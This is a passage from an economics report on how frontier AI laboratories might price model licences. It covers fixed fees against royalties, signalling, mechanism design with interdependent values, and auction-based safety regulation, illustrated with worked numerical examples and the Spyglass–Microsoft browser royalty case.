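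A licensee can also choose to earn nothing from the product. In the 1990s a small company called Spyglass held the commercial rights to Mosaic, an early web browser from the University of Illinois, and Microsoft based Internet Explorer on Mosaic. Microsoft then gave Explorer away to gain market share, as The Spokesman-Review's *Spyglass, Microsoft Settle Royalty Dispute* recounts. People often say that Spyglass had agreed to a share of Explorer's revenue and received nothing because there was none.

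Microsoft actually paid a flat fee for Windows 95, with no royalty per copy, according to The Seattle Times' *Spyglass Blames Loss On Microsoft* (1997). Contreras puts this fee at $2 million, after a first offer of $100,000. A later agreement for other systems, including the Macintosh and Windows 3.1, set a royalty on each copy Microsoft distributed, with a minimum quarterly payment. Elstrom (1997), in *Microsoft's $8 Million Goodbye to Spyglass*, adds that the royalties were capped at $5 million a year. Giving Explorer away therefore didn't reduce what Microsoft owed for each copy.

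On 2 January 1997, Spyglass said it couldn't work out how much Microsoft owed it above the minimum, because Microsoft had not reported how many copies it had distributed. Analysts had expected $1 million to $2 million for the last quarter of 1996, but Spyglass received $400,000. Spyglass announced an audit. Microsoft's spokesman replied that an audit would show Microsoft was ahead on its payments, since it had prepaid several million dollars.

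Three weeks later they settled, and the audit never took place. Microsoft and Spyglass' *Amendment #2 to Technology Cooperation Agreement, Including Amendment of OEM/Source License Agreement* (1997) gave Microsoft a permanent licence with no further royalties in exchange for $7.5 million in cash and up to $500,000 of software. Total cash came to $10.6 million, including $2.7 million already paid and another $400,000 due. The buyout was worth about 1.6 years of royalties at the cap. Whether Spyglass sold too cheaply depends on the number of copies, which no audit established.

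A revenue royalty on Explorer would have paid nothing. Spyglass did better to charge per copy, with a guaranteed minimum, but that still depends on someone counting the copies. The per-copy royalty also gave Microsoft a reason to buy its way out, because each additional free copy could increase its bill without bringing in any revenue. A company that gives away an AI assistant to sell advertising or office software would be in a similar position. Spyglass' *Form 10-K* (1997), filed after the settlement, still describes its usual licence as a royalty per copy with "significant minimum royalty commitments". But for a later browser built on the same technology, Spyglass owed the university a royalty on its net revenue, so the university's income depended on how well Spyglass could collect.

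### Licensees that compete with one another

A laboratory can use rivalry between its customers to charge higher fixed fees. Kamien and Tauman (1986), in *Fees Versus Royalties and the Private Value of a Patent*, studied an industry whose firms all make the same product. An inventor outside the industry has patented a cheaper way to make it and announces the licence terms first. Kamien and Tauman found that both the inventor and consumers do better with a fixed fee than with a unit royalty.

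Suppose two firms sell identical contract reviews, again at a price of 100 − *Q*. A review costs each firm $40 without the model and $15 with it. Each firm chooses how much to sell, taking the other's sales as given (*Cournot competition*). Without the model, each sells 20 and earns 400. If both have it, each earns 803 before paying for the licence. A firm that refuses while its rival accepts earns 136, so each will pay up to 667, and the laboratory collects 1,333. Each firm is left with 136, less than the 400 it earned before the model existed, but refusing the licence would not leave it any better off.

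Katz and Shapiro (1986) argue in *How to License Intangible Property* that when a research laboratory sells licences to competing firms, the amount each firm will pay depends on who else buys, so an ordinary posted price isn't the most profitable way to sell.

A unit royalty removes this pressure. The laboratory can charge at most $25 per review, since a higher rate would make a review cost more than the $40 it costs without the model. At $25 a licensee has the same costs as before, so a firm that refuses is at no disadvantage against a rival that accepts. The two firms still sell 40 reviews in total, and the laboratory collects $1,000. Customers gain nothing, because the price stays at $60, whereas with the fee it falls to $43.

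This ranking doesn't match what companies do. *Patent licensing in a Cournot oligopoly* (Sen and Tauman, 2018) cites a 1984 study that found 39 percent of corporate licences used only royalties, 13 percent only fees and 46 percent both. One explanation, besides private information, is that the ranking can reverse when the industry has many firms. *Fee versus royalty reconsidered* (Sen, 2005) showed this for an outside inventor facing straight-line demand like that in the example. Sen and Tauman extend the result to more general demand and to inventors that compete in the industry.

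| Contract | Two firms | Ten firms |
|---|---|---|
| Best fixed fee | 1,333 | 1,355 |
| Best unit royalty | 1,000 | 1,364 |
| Best fee plus unit royalty | 1,338 | 1,514 |

With ten firms, the laboratory earns the most from fixed fees by selling only three licences. Competition among those three firms lowers the price to about $36, which drives out the other seven but also reduces the profit that the fee can capture. Two licences would keep the price higher but leave part of the market to firms with high costs. In a very large industry the ideal number would be 2.4, but the laboratory has to sell a whole number of licences. A royalty avoids these problems because all ten firms can use the model, and the royalty stops them from cutting the price too far. The laboratory can then collect $25 on nearly every review.

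The best combination of a fee and a royalty raises even more. With ten firms, each pays a fee of about 31 and a royalty of about $20.50 per review. Sen and Tauman prove that in a sufficiently large industry, the most profitable combination always includes a positive royalty. They also prove that consumers pay more under pure royalties than under pure fees, and sometimes more than a monopolist using the new technology would charge. In the two-firm example, consumers pay $60 under pure royalties, while such a monopolist would charge $57.50.

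### A laboratory that competes with its licensees

Frontier laboratories also sell their own products. A laboratory may offer a coding assistant, for example, while its model powers other companies' coding tools. Wang (1998), in *Fee versus royalty licensing in a Cournot duopoly model*, found that a patent holder with one competitor can do better with a royalty than with a fixed fee when the innovation is *non-drastic*, meaning that a monopolist using it would still charge more than the old cost of production. The contract-review model meets this condition, since a monopolist using it would charge $57.50 and the old cost is $40.

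Suppose the laboratory itself is one of the two firms and delivers reviews for $15, while its rival's cost is $40 without a licence.

| Terms for the rival | Profit on the laboratory's own sales | Licence income | Laboratory's total |
|---|---|---|---|
| No licence | 1,344 | 0 | 1,344 |
| Fixed fee | 803 | 667 | 1,469 |
| Royalty of $25 per review | 1,344 | 292 | 1,636 |

With a fixed fee, the laboratory creates an equally strong competitor and loses 542 on its own sales. The royalty keeps the rival's cost at $40, so the laboratory protects its own sales and also collects a payment. Wang attributes the difference to the patent holder's cost advantage, which it keeps under a royalty but loses under a fee. The figures are rounded.

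A larger advantage can rule out a fixed-fee licence. If the rival's cost without the model were $60, the innovation would be drastic, meaning that the laboratory could take the whole market, and it could earn 1,806. Two equally strong firms would earn only 1,606 between them, so the rival couldn't offer a fee high enough to cover the profit the laboratory would lose to competition. Katz and Shapiro (1985), in *On the Licensing of Innovations*, also find that two rivals limited to fixed-fee licences don't license major innovations, while equally efficient firms tend to license minor ones.

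These models assume that a firm can produce more at the same unit cost. When costs rise steeply with output, *Fee versus royalty licensing in a Cournot duopoly with increasing marginal costs* finds that a patent holder that competes with its licensee prefers a royalty only for small innovations and a fixed fee for large ones. A laboratory short of computing power may be in this position, because it can't easily serve its rival's customers. The result would fit best if the licensee ran the model on its own machines.

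The patent models also assume that another use of the invention costs its owner nothing, whereas every token uses the laboratory's computing power. Only the part of the token price above this computing cost causes the output loss described above, since a firm that owned the model would have to pay the computing cost too. A laboratory could therefore sell tokens close to cost and charge a fixed fee for access, at least to customers that don't compete with it.

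The assumption that the patent holder is the only supplier carries over least well to frontier models. Xu and colleagues note that Cursor, which makes a coding tool, combines models from several developers. If another laboratory's model would let the rival deliver reviews for $20, the royalty can be no higher than $5. The licensing laboratory, which competes with the rival, still earns more total profit from a royalty than from a fixed fee (1,025 against 981). But its licence income falls from 292 to 125 under the royalty, and from 667 to 178 under the fee. A laboratory can charge only for its model's advantage over the best available substitute, and that advantage may be small even for a very capable model.

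In both versions, the contract that is better for the laboratory brings in less licence income. The royalty makes the laboratory more money by protecting its own sales from its rival, and those sales appear in its accounts as product revenue. If an earmark for safety work covered only licence income, a laboratory that chose the more profitable contract would put less money into safety. An earmark on all model revenue would also take a share of the revenue from the sales that the royalty protects.

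## Pricing a model whose important properties cannot be observed

So far, the laboratory and the licensee have agreed on what the model can do, and only the licensee's earnings have been uncertain. Real models are harder to price because the licensee may not know how good the model is, the laboratory may not know what the licensee will do with it, and both may overlook a dangerous defect. A contract can tie payments only to things that somebody eventually observes, so it matters who knows what at signing and what is discovered afterwards.

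| At signing | Example | What somebody observes later | When |
|---|---|---|---|
| The laboratory knows the model's quality and the licensee doesn't | How often the molecules a model proposes turn out to be toxic | The licensee's own results | Weeks for office software, years for a drug |
| The licensee knows its intended use and the laboratory doesn't | A firm buys a model for customer service but plans to run scams with it | Usage through an API, or whatever the licensee reports | At once through an API, otherwise at the next report or audit |
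| Neither knows of a hidden defect | The model writes insecure code in rare circumstances | The failure, if anyone traces it to the model | Perhaps after years, perhaps never |
| The harm falls on outsiders | Criminals use a licensee's product for fraud | Victims see their losses but may not know which model played a part | Often after the licensee has paid |

Ordinary API customers can try a model for a few dollars before they commit, so the laboratory knows little more than they do about the model's everyday quality. It knows much more when results take years, as in drug development, or when it builds a version for one licensee. Trials are also unlikely to reveal rare defects. If a model fails dangerously once in a million uses, a customer who runs 10,000 tests has about a 1 percent chance of seeing the failure. The customer would need about three million tests to raise that chance to 95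 percent.

### Signalling quality through the contract

When only the laboratory knows how good its model is, the licensee can learn something from the kind of payment the laboratory asks for. Suppose a model will earn the licensee either $100 million or $40 million with equal probability, and the licensee has no other costs. If every laboratory asked for a fixed fee, the licensee would pay at most the average, $70 million, for either model.

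The owner of a strong model can do better with an 80 percent royalty, which brings in 80. The same royalty on a weak model would bring in only 32. Once owners of strong models ask for royalties, a licensee will take a request for a fixed fee as a sign of a weak model and pay no more than 40. The owner of a weak model still prefers that 40 to the 32 from a royalty. The two owners therefore choose different contracts, so the licensee can tell which model it is getting.

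Economists call it *signalling* when a party with good news makes a choice that would cost too much for a party with bad news. *Technology Transfer under Asymmetric Information* (Gallini and Wright, 1990) shows that a patent licensor who knows more than the licensee about an innovation's value can signal that value with a royalty based on output, but may have to leave some of the gain with the licensee.

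In the example, the owner of the strong model would like to charge a fixed fee on top of the royalty, but the fee can't exceed 8. With a fee of 8, the owner of a weak model would earn 8 + 32 = 40 from the same contract, as much as it gets by admitting that its model is weak. If the fee were larger, the owner of a weak model would offer the same contract, and the licensee could no longer trust the offer as a sign of a strong model. The strong model's owner can earn at most 88, which leaves the licensee 12. At a royalty rate *r* the maximum is 40 + 60*r*, so a higher rate would leave the licensee less. But high rates also discourage the licensee from selling and investing, as in the contract-review example.

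A laboratory could instead try to prove the model's quality directly, but Gallini and Wright warn that the information may help the licensee imitate the innovation. For example, a customer with a long free trial of a frontier model could train its own model on the answers. A royalty lets the laboratory back its claim of quality while revealing less.

Royalties can also arise when the licensee knows more than the licensor. Beggs (1992), in *The Licensing of Patents under Asymmetric Information*, explains them with a model in which the licensee knows what the patent is worth and proposes the contract. Savva and Taneri (2014), in *The Role of Equity, Royalty, and Fixed Fees in Technology Licensing*, study universities that know less than the spin-off companies they license to. Royalties reduce the value of these deals, but the distortion helps the university tell one kind of spin-off from another.

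So a royalty means different things depending on who chose it. A laboratory that asks for one probably has a strong model, while a licensee that prefers one to a fixed fee probably expects low sales, like the weak firm that took the royalty from the menu of contracts. An outsider who sees only the signed contract can't tell which explanation applies.

The laboratory can also delay licensing. Marie-Laure Allain and her co-authors study ideas whose value becomes clearer to buyers during development. They show that the information gap can lead firms to hand over a technology at the wrong stage, and licences between biotechnology firms and large drug companies fit their predictions. A laboratory that waited would run the drug programme itself until it had convincing results, although the drug company would probably do that work better.

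### Defects that appear after the payments end

The royalty separated the two models because the weak one earned less while the laboratory was collecting royalties. Now suppose both models earn 100 during a five-year royalty period, but the weak one has a hidden flaw that costs the licensee 60 in the sixth year, so it is still worth only 40 overall. An 80 percent royalty pays 80 on either model, so the owner of the weak model asks for it too, and the licensee learns nothing from the offer.

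The licensee also has reason to refuse, because it would keep 20 with a strong model and lose 40 with a weak one, an average loss of 10. The highest rate it would accept is 70 percent, which gives the laboratory 70 from either model. The laboratory could get the same amount from a fixed fee when nobody could tell the models apart.

In theory, making the laboratory share the later loss solves the problem. If it has to cover 80 percent of the damage from the flaw, a laboratory with a weak model pays back 48 and keeps 32, so it again prefers the fixed fee of 40. In practice, the licensee would have to notice the flaw and prove that the model caused the loss, and the laboratory would have to be able to pay in year six.

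A laboratory that doesn't know about the flaw can't signal anything about it, but the contract still affects whether it looks for one. Suppose such a flaw has a 10 percent chance of existing, and a test costing 2 would find it in time for a free repair. The test saves 6 on average, so it is worth doing. A laboratory that collects a fixed fee, or a royalty that ends in year five, gains only protection for its reputation from the test. A laboratory that must cover 80 percent of the loss saves 4.8 on average and runs the test, while one that must cover only 20 percent saves 1.2 and doesn't. The licensee could write the test into the contract, but only if it knows which test to ask for.

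### Values that depend on other people's information

Suppose two banks are considering the same fraud-detection model, and each has tested it on its own records. If one bank's test went badly, the other should expect less from the model too. Economists call values *interdependent* when a licence's value to one party depends on information that others hold. Bank *i* has a private signal *s<sub>i</sub>*, and its value for an outcome *k* (who gets a licence) is *v<sub>i</sub><sup>k</sup>*(*s*<sub>1</sub>, …, *s<sub>n</sub>*) rather than *v<sub>i</sub><sup>k</sup>*(*s<sub>i</sub>*).

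#### Side bets on what others will report

Jacques Crémer and Richard McLean showed in the 1980s that a seller can use side bets to capture the entire gain from trade if the buyers' private information is correlated. Suppose a licence is worth 100 to a bank whose test went well and 40 to a bank whose test went badly. Each result is equally likely, and two banks get the same result 80 percent of the time. The laboratory asks each bank for its result and charges it 100 if it reports a good one and 40 if it reports a bad one. A bank that reports a bad result must also accept a bet in which it receives 20 if the other bank reports a bad result too, and pays 80 if the other reports a good one.

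A bank with a bad result breaks even on this bet on average, because it has a four-in-five chance of winning 20 and a one-in-five chance of losing 80. A bank that lied about a good result would lose an average of 60 on the bet, which cancels the 60 it saved on the fee. A slightly larger bet would make honesty strictly better than lying. The laboratory collects an average of 70 per bank, the full value of the licences, whereas a single fixed fee would raise at most 50.

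A buyer's beliefs, *p*(*s*<sub>−*i*</sub> | *s<sub>i</sub>*), are the probabilities it gives to the other buyers' signals after seeing its own. The general result applies when each buyer has finitely many possible signals and its beliefs after seeing one signal are never a weighted average of its beliefs after seeing the others. The seller can then design bets that cost an honest buyer nothing on average and cost a dishonest one as much as the seller likes. The proof assumes that buyers care only about their average payoff, can pay any loss and don't collude, and that everyone knows the probabilities.

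Those assumptions are hard to meet. In the example, a bank with a bad result sometimes pays 120 for a licence worth 40. If the banks' results agreed only 55 percent of the time, the bet would have to pay 270 on a win and cost 330 on a loss. The banks could also collude by always reporting bad results, and each would then pay only 20.

Abhishek and colleagues raise the economist Robert Wilson's objection that payments in such schemes depend on the exact probabilities, whereas an ordinary auction has the same rules whatever buyers believe. Tian (2026), in *A General Theory of Dynamic Mechanism Design*, adds that when signals vary continuously, a fixed penalty based on the square of the error may fail to deter very small lies. A bank that reports 80 instead of 81 on a test saves a little on its fee, but the penalty is less than the saving.

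#### Information that doesn't affect the person who has it

In 2001 Philippe Jehiel and Benny Moldovanu proved a limit on what any scheme of reports and payments can achieve. Suppose a security firm wants an exclusive licence to a model that finds software flaws, and the licence would earn it 100. Only the firm knows whether it can stop the model from leaking. A leak would cost other companies 150, so the laboratory should grant the licence only if the firm can prevent one.

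The firm earns 100 whether its tool is secure or leaky, so it would accept the same fees and royalties in both cases. The laboratory can ask about security, but the firm has the same reasons to answer "secure" either way. For the same reason, a laboratory can't use price alone to screen out a dangerous use that is as profitable as a harmless one.

The efficient outcome *k*\* maximises Σ<sub>*j*</sub> *v<sub>j</sub><sup>k</sup>*(*s*), the sum of everybody's values. Buyer *i* chooses its report by comparing only its own values, *v<sub>i</sub><sup>k</sup>*. If two of its possible signals lead it to the same comparison but have different efficient outcomes, no payment based on reports can separate the two signals. Jehiel and Moldovanu showed that, because of this conflict, no scheme is efficient outside special cases when signals have several parts and are independent across buyers.

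The theorem does not rule out efficient outcomes in every case. If signals are correlated, side bets may get bidders to reveal their information. If each signal is a single number, versions of the second-price auction can reach the efficient outcome under further conditions. However, *Efficient and Dominance Solvable Auctions with Interdependent Valuations* finds that these auctions also have many inefficient equilibria and gives conditions that rule them out.

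#### Settling payments after the outcome

The impossibility result also assumes that the parties settle all payments before anyone knows how the deal turned out. *Mechanism Design with Interdependent Valuations* (Mezzetti, 2004) drops that assumption. In its mechanism, the participants first report their signals, and the seller chooses an outcome. The participants then see what they have gained or lost, report that too, and only then make the final payments.

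Participant *i* receives the sum of the gains that the others report, *t<sub>i</sub>* = Σ<sub>*j*≠*i*</sub> *û<sub>j</sub>*, and pays if that sum is negative. Its total, including its own gain *u<sub>i</sub>*, equals the gain of the whole group, so it wants the efficient outcome. A security firm with a leaky tool would earn 100 from the licence but pay 150 for the other companies' losses, so it does better by admitting the problem and going without the licence. The scheme works much like a law that makes a licensee liable for all the harm it causes.

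In a companion paper of the same title, Mezzetti (2007) gives conditions under which two rounds of reports let an uninformed seller capture all or nearly all of the gain from trade. That scheme heavily fines losing bidders whose earlier reports don't fit the value the winner later reports. Abhishek and colleagues doubt that buyers would take part, because the winner has no incentive either to lie or to be honest. The efficient scheme has a similar weakness. The other companies' loss reports change what the security firm pays but not what those companies receive, so a company that wanted to hurt the firm could exaggerate its loss without receiving any less.

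Even if everyone is honest, getting both sides to participate is a problem. *Efficient Bilateral Trade with Interdependent Values* (Kunimoto and Zhang, 2020) gives an example with one buyer and one seller in which a two-stage scheme of this kind is efficient and encourages honesty, but never guarantees that both sides want to trade.

For frontier models, the biggest obstacles are probably delay and the licensee's limited assets. The parties would have to leave the final payments unsettled for as long as a defect might stay hidden. If a firm worth $500 million causes $10 billion of damage, it can pay only a twentieth of it. The scheme works best for harms that appear quickly, have identifiable victims and cost less than the licensee is worth.

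### Payments for not selling

An *externality* is a cost or benefit of a deal that falls on people outside it. Those who would bear a cost may be willing to pay to stop the deal. Suppose one company would pay 100 for an exclusive licence to a model, and two others, which have no use for the model, would each pay 70 to prevent the sale. The laboratory can raise more by not selling (140) than by selling (100).

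Jehiel, Moldovanu and Stacchetti (1996), in *How (Not) to Sell Nuclear Weapons*, worked out the most that a seller can raise in this way. Let *π<sub>i</sub>* be what the object is worth to buyer *i*, *α<sub>ij</sub>* the harm that buyer *j* suffers if *i* gets it, and *a<sub>i</sub>* the worst harm that *i* could suffer from anyone else's purchase. If everyone knows these numbers, the seller's maximum revenue is

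*R* = Σ<sub>*i*</sub> *a<sub>i</sub>* + max{0, max<sub>*i*</sub>(*π<sub>i</sub>* − Σ<sub>*j*≠*i*</sub> *α<sub>ij</sub>*)}.

In the example this comes to 140 + max{0, 100 − 140} = 140. If the harm to each outsider were 40 instead of 70, the total would be 80 + 20 = 100, and the laboratory would sell. The seller gets the money by threatening to make the sale that each party fears most if that party refuses to take part.

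The threat to sell is believable with two outsiders, because if one refuses to pay, the laboratory earns more by selling for 100 than by accepting 70 from the other. But suppose ten outsiders would each lose 14, which is still 140 in all. If one refuses, the laboratory can collect 126 from the other nine, which is more than it would get by selling. Each outsider can therefore hope that the rest will pay. Jehiel and colleagues assume that the seller can bind itself to its threats in advance, which a laboratory would find difficult. The harm from misuse of a frontier model might also fall on millions of people, so a government would probably have to pay on their behalf.

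Jehiel and colleagues' motivating case is Ukraine, which had 176 intercontinental missiles on its soil after the Soviet Union broke up and agreed to give up nuclear weapons. In 1994 the United States gave it $350 million in economic aid and $350 million towards dismantling the weapons. President Clinton added another $200 million, and Russia reportedly cancelled about $900 million of debt. Jehiel and colleagues cite an estimate that a working arsenal would have cost Ukraine more than $5 billion a year, so it had a strong reason to disarm even without these payments.

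A laboratory that accepts money for not selling a model still has the model, whereas Ukraine could show that it had destroyed its missiles. The laboratory could sell the model a year later or ask for another payment, and a rival could sell a similar one. The theory covers a single object with a single owner, so it overstates what anyone would pay one laboratory not to sell its model.

Jehiel and colleagues also study buyers who privately know both the object's value to them and the harm their purchase would do to others. They prove that a buyer's chance of winning can't depend on what the buyer knows about that harm, for the same reason that the security firm's answer was worthless.

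In one example, two buyers each have a value for the object and would do some harm to the other by winning it, with both amounts drawn independently between 0 and 1. The seller earns the most by selling only to a buyer whose value is above 0.75. A buyer with a value of 0.8 that would do 0.9 of harm can therefore win, while a harmless buyer with a value of 0.7 can't. Even buyers with no chance of winning pay 0.375 each, because they fear what would happen if they stayed out. The seller raises about 1.11 on average, compared with 0.42 if the object harmed nobody. A laboratory that could sell on these terms would earn more from a dangerous model than from a safe one.

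### An auction that rewards measured safety

If the parties to a licence ignore harm to others, a regulator can try to measure a model's safety before release. Bornstein, Che and colleagues (2024) design a scheme in *Auction-Based Regulation for Artificial Intelligence* in which developers compete for rewards by making their models safer. The licence in this scheme is a government permit rather than a commercial licence.

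The regulator announces a minimum compliance score. Developers decide how much to spend on compliance and submit their models. The regulator rejects any model below the minimum and pairs the rest at random. The developer of the safer model in each pair wins a premium, such as a tax credit or faster approval. Economists call this an *all-pay auction* because developers pay their bids (the money they spend on compliance) whether their models win, lose or are rejected.

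Let *p* be the cost of reaching the minimum, *d* the value of releasing the model and *v* the value of the premium to a developer. A developer that spends *b* ends up with −*b* if its model fails, *d* − *b* if the model passes but loses its pair, and *d* + *v* − *b* if it wins. Without the premium, nobody would spend more than *p*. With it, the best strategy is to spend

*b* = *p* + *vF*(*v*) − ∫<sub>0</sub><sup>*v*</sup> *F*(*z*) d*z*,

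where *F*(*v*) is the share of developers to whom the premium is worth *v* or less. Suppose reaching the minimum costs $20 million, every developer takes part, and the premium is worth anything from nothing to $10 million, with all values equally likely. A developer then spends 20 + *v*²/20. One that values the premium at the full $10 million spends $25 million, and the average is about $21.7 million.

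Bornstein and colleagues simulate developers whose values follow either a flat or a bell-shaped distribution. Average spending by participants is up to 20 percent higher than under a plain minimum standard, and participation is up to 15 percent higher. The extra participants are developers who wouldn't recover the cost of compliance from release alone. The 20 percent figure measures spending, although the paper's abstract describes it as a rise in compliance rates. The safety gained from the extra spending depends on a cost curve that nobody has measured for frontier models.

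The design formally assumes that higher compliance always costs more and that the developer and the regulator evaluate the model on data from the same distribution, although an appendix covers the case where the distributions differ. The regulator must also be able to combine everything it cares about into one score, or at least rank the models.

To support the first assumption, Bornstein and colleagues trained small image classifiers to identify gender from photographs of faces. As they raised a minority racial group's share of the training data from 5 to 50 percent, a measure of unfairness fell from 22.6 to 9.4. This is reasonable evidence that better data improves one kind of fairness in one small system, but we can infer little from it about whether a developer can reduce the chance of a rare catastrophe by spending money.

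One proposed example of a broader score comes from the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that grades AI companies by averaging expert assessments of areas such as safety benchmarks, resistance to attacks and preparation for extreme risks. A regulator could rank developers in the same way. But a model with a defect that every expert missed would still score well, and the premium would encourage developers to spend on whatever the score covers.

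The scheme funds safety without licence revenue, because each developer spends its bid on its own model instead of paying it to the regulator. If the premium is a tax credit, the public pays for it.

### When safety affects revenue

A royalty rewards a laboratory for safety only to the extent that safety raises the licensee's revenue. Suppose a laboratory could spend 2 on a safeguard that would prevent an accident. On average, the accident would cost the licensee 10 in lost sales and outsiders 90 in damage. With a 5 percent royalty, the laboratory would gain only 0.5 from the safeguard, so it would have no financial reason to build it. The royalty would have to exceed 20 percent for the laboratory to profit from the safeguard, even though the safeguard would prevent losses of 100. If the laboratory had already collected a fixed fee instead, the safeguard would earn it nothing more from this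 licence.

Suppose the outsiders can sue the licensee for the full 90. A revenue royalty still leaves the laboratory with a gain of only 0.5, because damages raise the licensee's costs but don't reduce its sales. A 5 percent profit share would give the laboratory a gain of 5 if the contract counts damages among the agreed costs, and the laboratory would then build the safeguard. So a profit share can encourage safety much more strongly than a revenue royalty at the same rate, but only where courts make the licensee pay for the harm.

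Some safeguards reduce revenue. If a filter that blocks dangerous requests also turns away legitimate sales worth 30, a laboratory collecting a 5 percent royalty loses 1.5, and a safety body funded by that royalty would lose money too. A fixed fee wouldn't fall after signing, so in this case it interferes less with safety than the royalty does.

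## How deployment and downstream use change licence revenue

A royalty depends on what the licensee sells after both sides agree on the rate. Those sales grow if the licensee and the laboratory keep improving the product, and shrink if a cheaper model appears or the laboratory restricts what its model will do. A fixed fee brings in the same amount in all these cases, although a careful licensee will have considered these possibilities before agreeing to it.

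### Splitting the revenue before anyone invests

*Fine-Tuning Games* (Laufer, Kleinberg and Heidari, 2023) studies a developer of a general model and a specialist that adapts the model for one field. The developer and specialist first bargain over how to split the revenue. The developer then decides how good to make the model, and the specialist decides how much to improve it for its customers. The developer receives a share *δ* of the revenue, the specialist receives 1 − *δ*, and each pays its own costs.

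Solving the game starts with the specialist's decision. Suppose revenue equals the product's final performance, and each side's cost is the square of the performance it adds. A specialist that adds *x* gains (1 − *δ*)*x* and pays *x*², so its profit is highest at *x* = (1 − *δ*)/2. This amount doesn't depend on how good the model already is, so the developer can ignore the specialist's choice when choosing its own investment. The developer gains *δ* for each unit of performance it adds, so its profit is highest when it adds *δ*/2.

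| Developer's share | Developer adds | Specialist adds | Revenue | Total cost | Surplus |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 1/2 | 1/2 | 1/4 | 1/4 |
| Half | 1/4 | 1/4 | 1/2 | 1/8 | 3/8 |
| All | 1/2 | 0 | 1/2 | 1/4 | 1/4 |

Revenue is the same in every row. The equal split leaves more surplus because two small improvements cost less than one large one. A single company that owned both businesses would add 1/2 at each stage, for a higher surplus of 1/2, because it would keep every dollar its investment brought in.

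A developer that could set the split would still take all the revenue here, since that earns it 1/4, while an equal split earns it only 3/16. Laufer and colleagues find that with costs of this kind, the developer voluntarily gives up revenue only when the specialist can improve the model at lower cost. If the specialist's costs are half the developer's, the developer's best share is two thirds, which earns it 1/3. The developer never prefers a share below half, however low the specialist's costs are.

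Adding a fixed fee changes the developer's choice. The developer can offer the equal split and also charge the specialist 3/16 at signing. That is all the specialist would earn, so the developer collects the full 3/8. A fee with no royalty does worse, because a developer that already has its money adds nothing, as in the top row of the table.

The royalty rate also affects whether specialists adapt the model at all. Laufer and colleagues call a specialist a *contributor* if it improves the model before selling it, a *free-rider* if it sells the model as is, and an *abstainer* if it does not sell it. Suppose a legal software firm could earn $10 million by selling an unmodified model, after spending $6 million on integration and marketing. The first dollar it spent on adaptation would bring in another $1.50, and later dollars less.

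At a royalty below 33 percent, the firm keeps more than a dollar of that $1.50, so it contributes. Between 33 and 40 percent, adaptation would lose money, but the firm's share of the $10 million still covers the $6 million, so it free-rides. Above 40 percent it abstains, and the laboratory receives nothing. A firm that can't cover its initial costs but would gain from a little adaptation contributes if some larger investment would make the product profitable, and abstains otherwise.

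High royalty rates matter less to a developer with many customers. Suppose ten specialists in separate fields each pay 10 percent of their revenue. One improvement to the general model raises revenue in all ten fields, so the developer invests as much as it would for a single specialist that paid over all its revenue. In the squared-cost example, the developer earns 0.70 after costs, compared with 0.25 from the single specialist, and each of the ten keeps 90 percent of its revenue. This is probably the best argument for low royalties on a general-purpose model, but it fails if the ten specialists sell to the same customers.

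The game assumes that both sides know each other's costs and agree on the split before the developer invests. Most customers of a frontier model sign up after the laboratory has built it, so their royalties can encourage work on the next version but not on the one they are buying. Customers may also be unable to retrain the model. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra*, the reference page for the company's flagship model, lists fine-tuning (further training on a customer's own data) as unsupported. The specialist then contributes only instructions, data and the software around the model.

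### Keeping the licensee

A licensee that has adapted one model may later switch to another. Xu and colleagues study this choice over two periods, with a rival model arriving in the second. In the first period, the developer sets a fee per use (a unit royalty) and decides how open to make its model. Openness makes the model easier to adapt, so the licensee invests more and people use the product more. But published tools and technical details also make the rival's model easier to adapt later.

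Use of the product works in the developer's favour. As users respond, the deployer learns how to adapt this particular model more cheaply. The feedback doesn't improve the model itself. When both developers offer the same terms in the second period, the deployer stays if

*kQ* ≥ *η*,

where *Q* is use in the first period, *k* is how much the deployer learns from each unit of use, and *η* is the model's openness in the first period. A lower fee raises *Q*, so it helps to keep the deployer.

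The developer's best choice depends on *k*. The table applies Xu and colleagues' formulas to one of their numerical examples, in which each use earns the deployer 5, the developer charges either 2.5 or 0.5, and full openness is 1.5.

| Learning (*k*) | Best strategy | First fee | Openness | Income, period 1 | Income, period 2 | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.10 | "Harvest": charge a lot and let the deployer leave | 2.5 | 1.50 | 7.81 | 0 | 7.81 |
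| 0.21 | "Defend": charge a lot but restrict openness | 2.5 | 0.36 | 4.24 | 3.81 | 8.05 |
| 0.25 | "Dominate": charge little to build up use | 0.5 | 1.29 | 2.57 | 6.43 | 9.00 |

In the last row, the developer earns the least at first but the most in total, because 71 percent of its income comes in the second period. Judging the licence by its first year would therefore lead to the wrong strategy. If a government required full openness, the deployer would leave in the second period even if the developer had charged the low fee. The developer would therefore charge the high fee instead, and its income would fall from 9.00 to 7.81.

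Keeping the deployer is harder if its experience also helps it adapt the rival's model. That is likely for a company such as Cursor, which works with several developers' models and can build tests and tools that work with all of them. Xu and colleagues also assume that the competing models are about equally capable and that the rival always charges the low fee. They suggest measuring *k* by giving teams different amounts of experience with one model and comparing their costs on new tasks. The values in the table are only illustrative.

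### How long the royalty lasts

Suppose a licensee's product brings in $1 billion in its first year, and the laboratory receives a 10 percent royalty, or $100 million. If revenue halves every year, the payments are $100 million, $50 million, $25 million and so on. They total $175 million after three years and approach $200 million if the licence continues. If revenue doubles every year, the laboratory collects $700 million in three years. A one-time fee of $300 million in place of the royalty would be a good deal for the laboratory in the first case and a bad one in the second, even though first-year revenue is the same in both.

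How long a royalty lasts depends heavily on what the contract attaches it to. A drug can sell for many years after the model that helped find it is obsolete, so a royalty on the drug can keep paying. A royalty on products that run on a named model stops when the licensee moves to a newer model, perhaps within months.

A *successor clause* extends the royalty to later models. The parties have to decide whether "successor" includes, for example, a small, cheap model that the laboratory derived from the large one, or only the next flagship. If the definition is narrow, the licensee can easily escape the royalty by changing models. A broad definition can oblige the licensee to pay for years on a product to which the original model contributed little, so the licensee will want a lower rate in return.

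The contract can also set a *minimum payment*, which the licensee owes even if sales are poor, and a *cap*, above which it owes nothing more. Spyglass's agreement with Microsoft had both.

| Terms | Three-year total if revenue halves each year | Three-year total if revenue doubles each year |
|---|---|---|
| 10% royalty, successors included | $175m | $700m |
| 10% royalty, no successor clause, licensee changes model after a year | $100m | $100m |
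| 10% royalty with a minimum of $60m a year | $220m | $700m |
| 10% royalty with a cap of $150m a year | $175m | $400m |
| 10% royalty with both the minimum and the cap | $220m | $400m |

Every row except the second assumes that successors are included. If both paths are equally likely, the plain royalty averages $437.5 million and the contract with both limits averages $310 million. The laboratory would give up an average of $127.5 million for a steadier income, which would be a high price unless it relied on this one licence to pay salaries.

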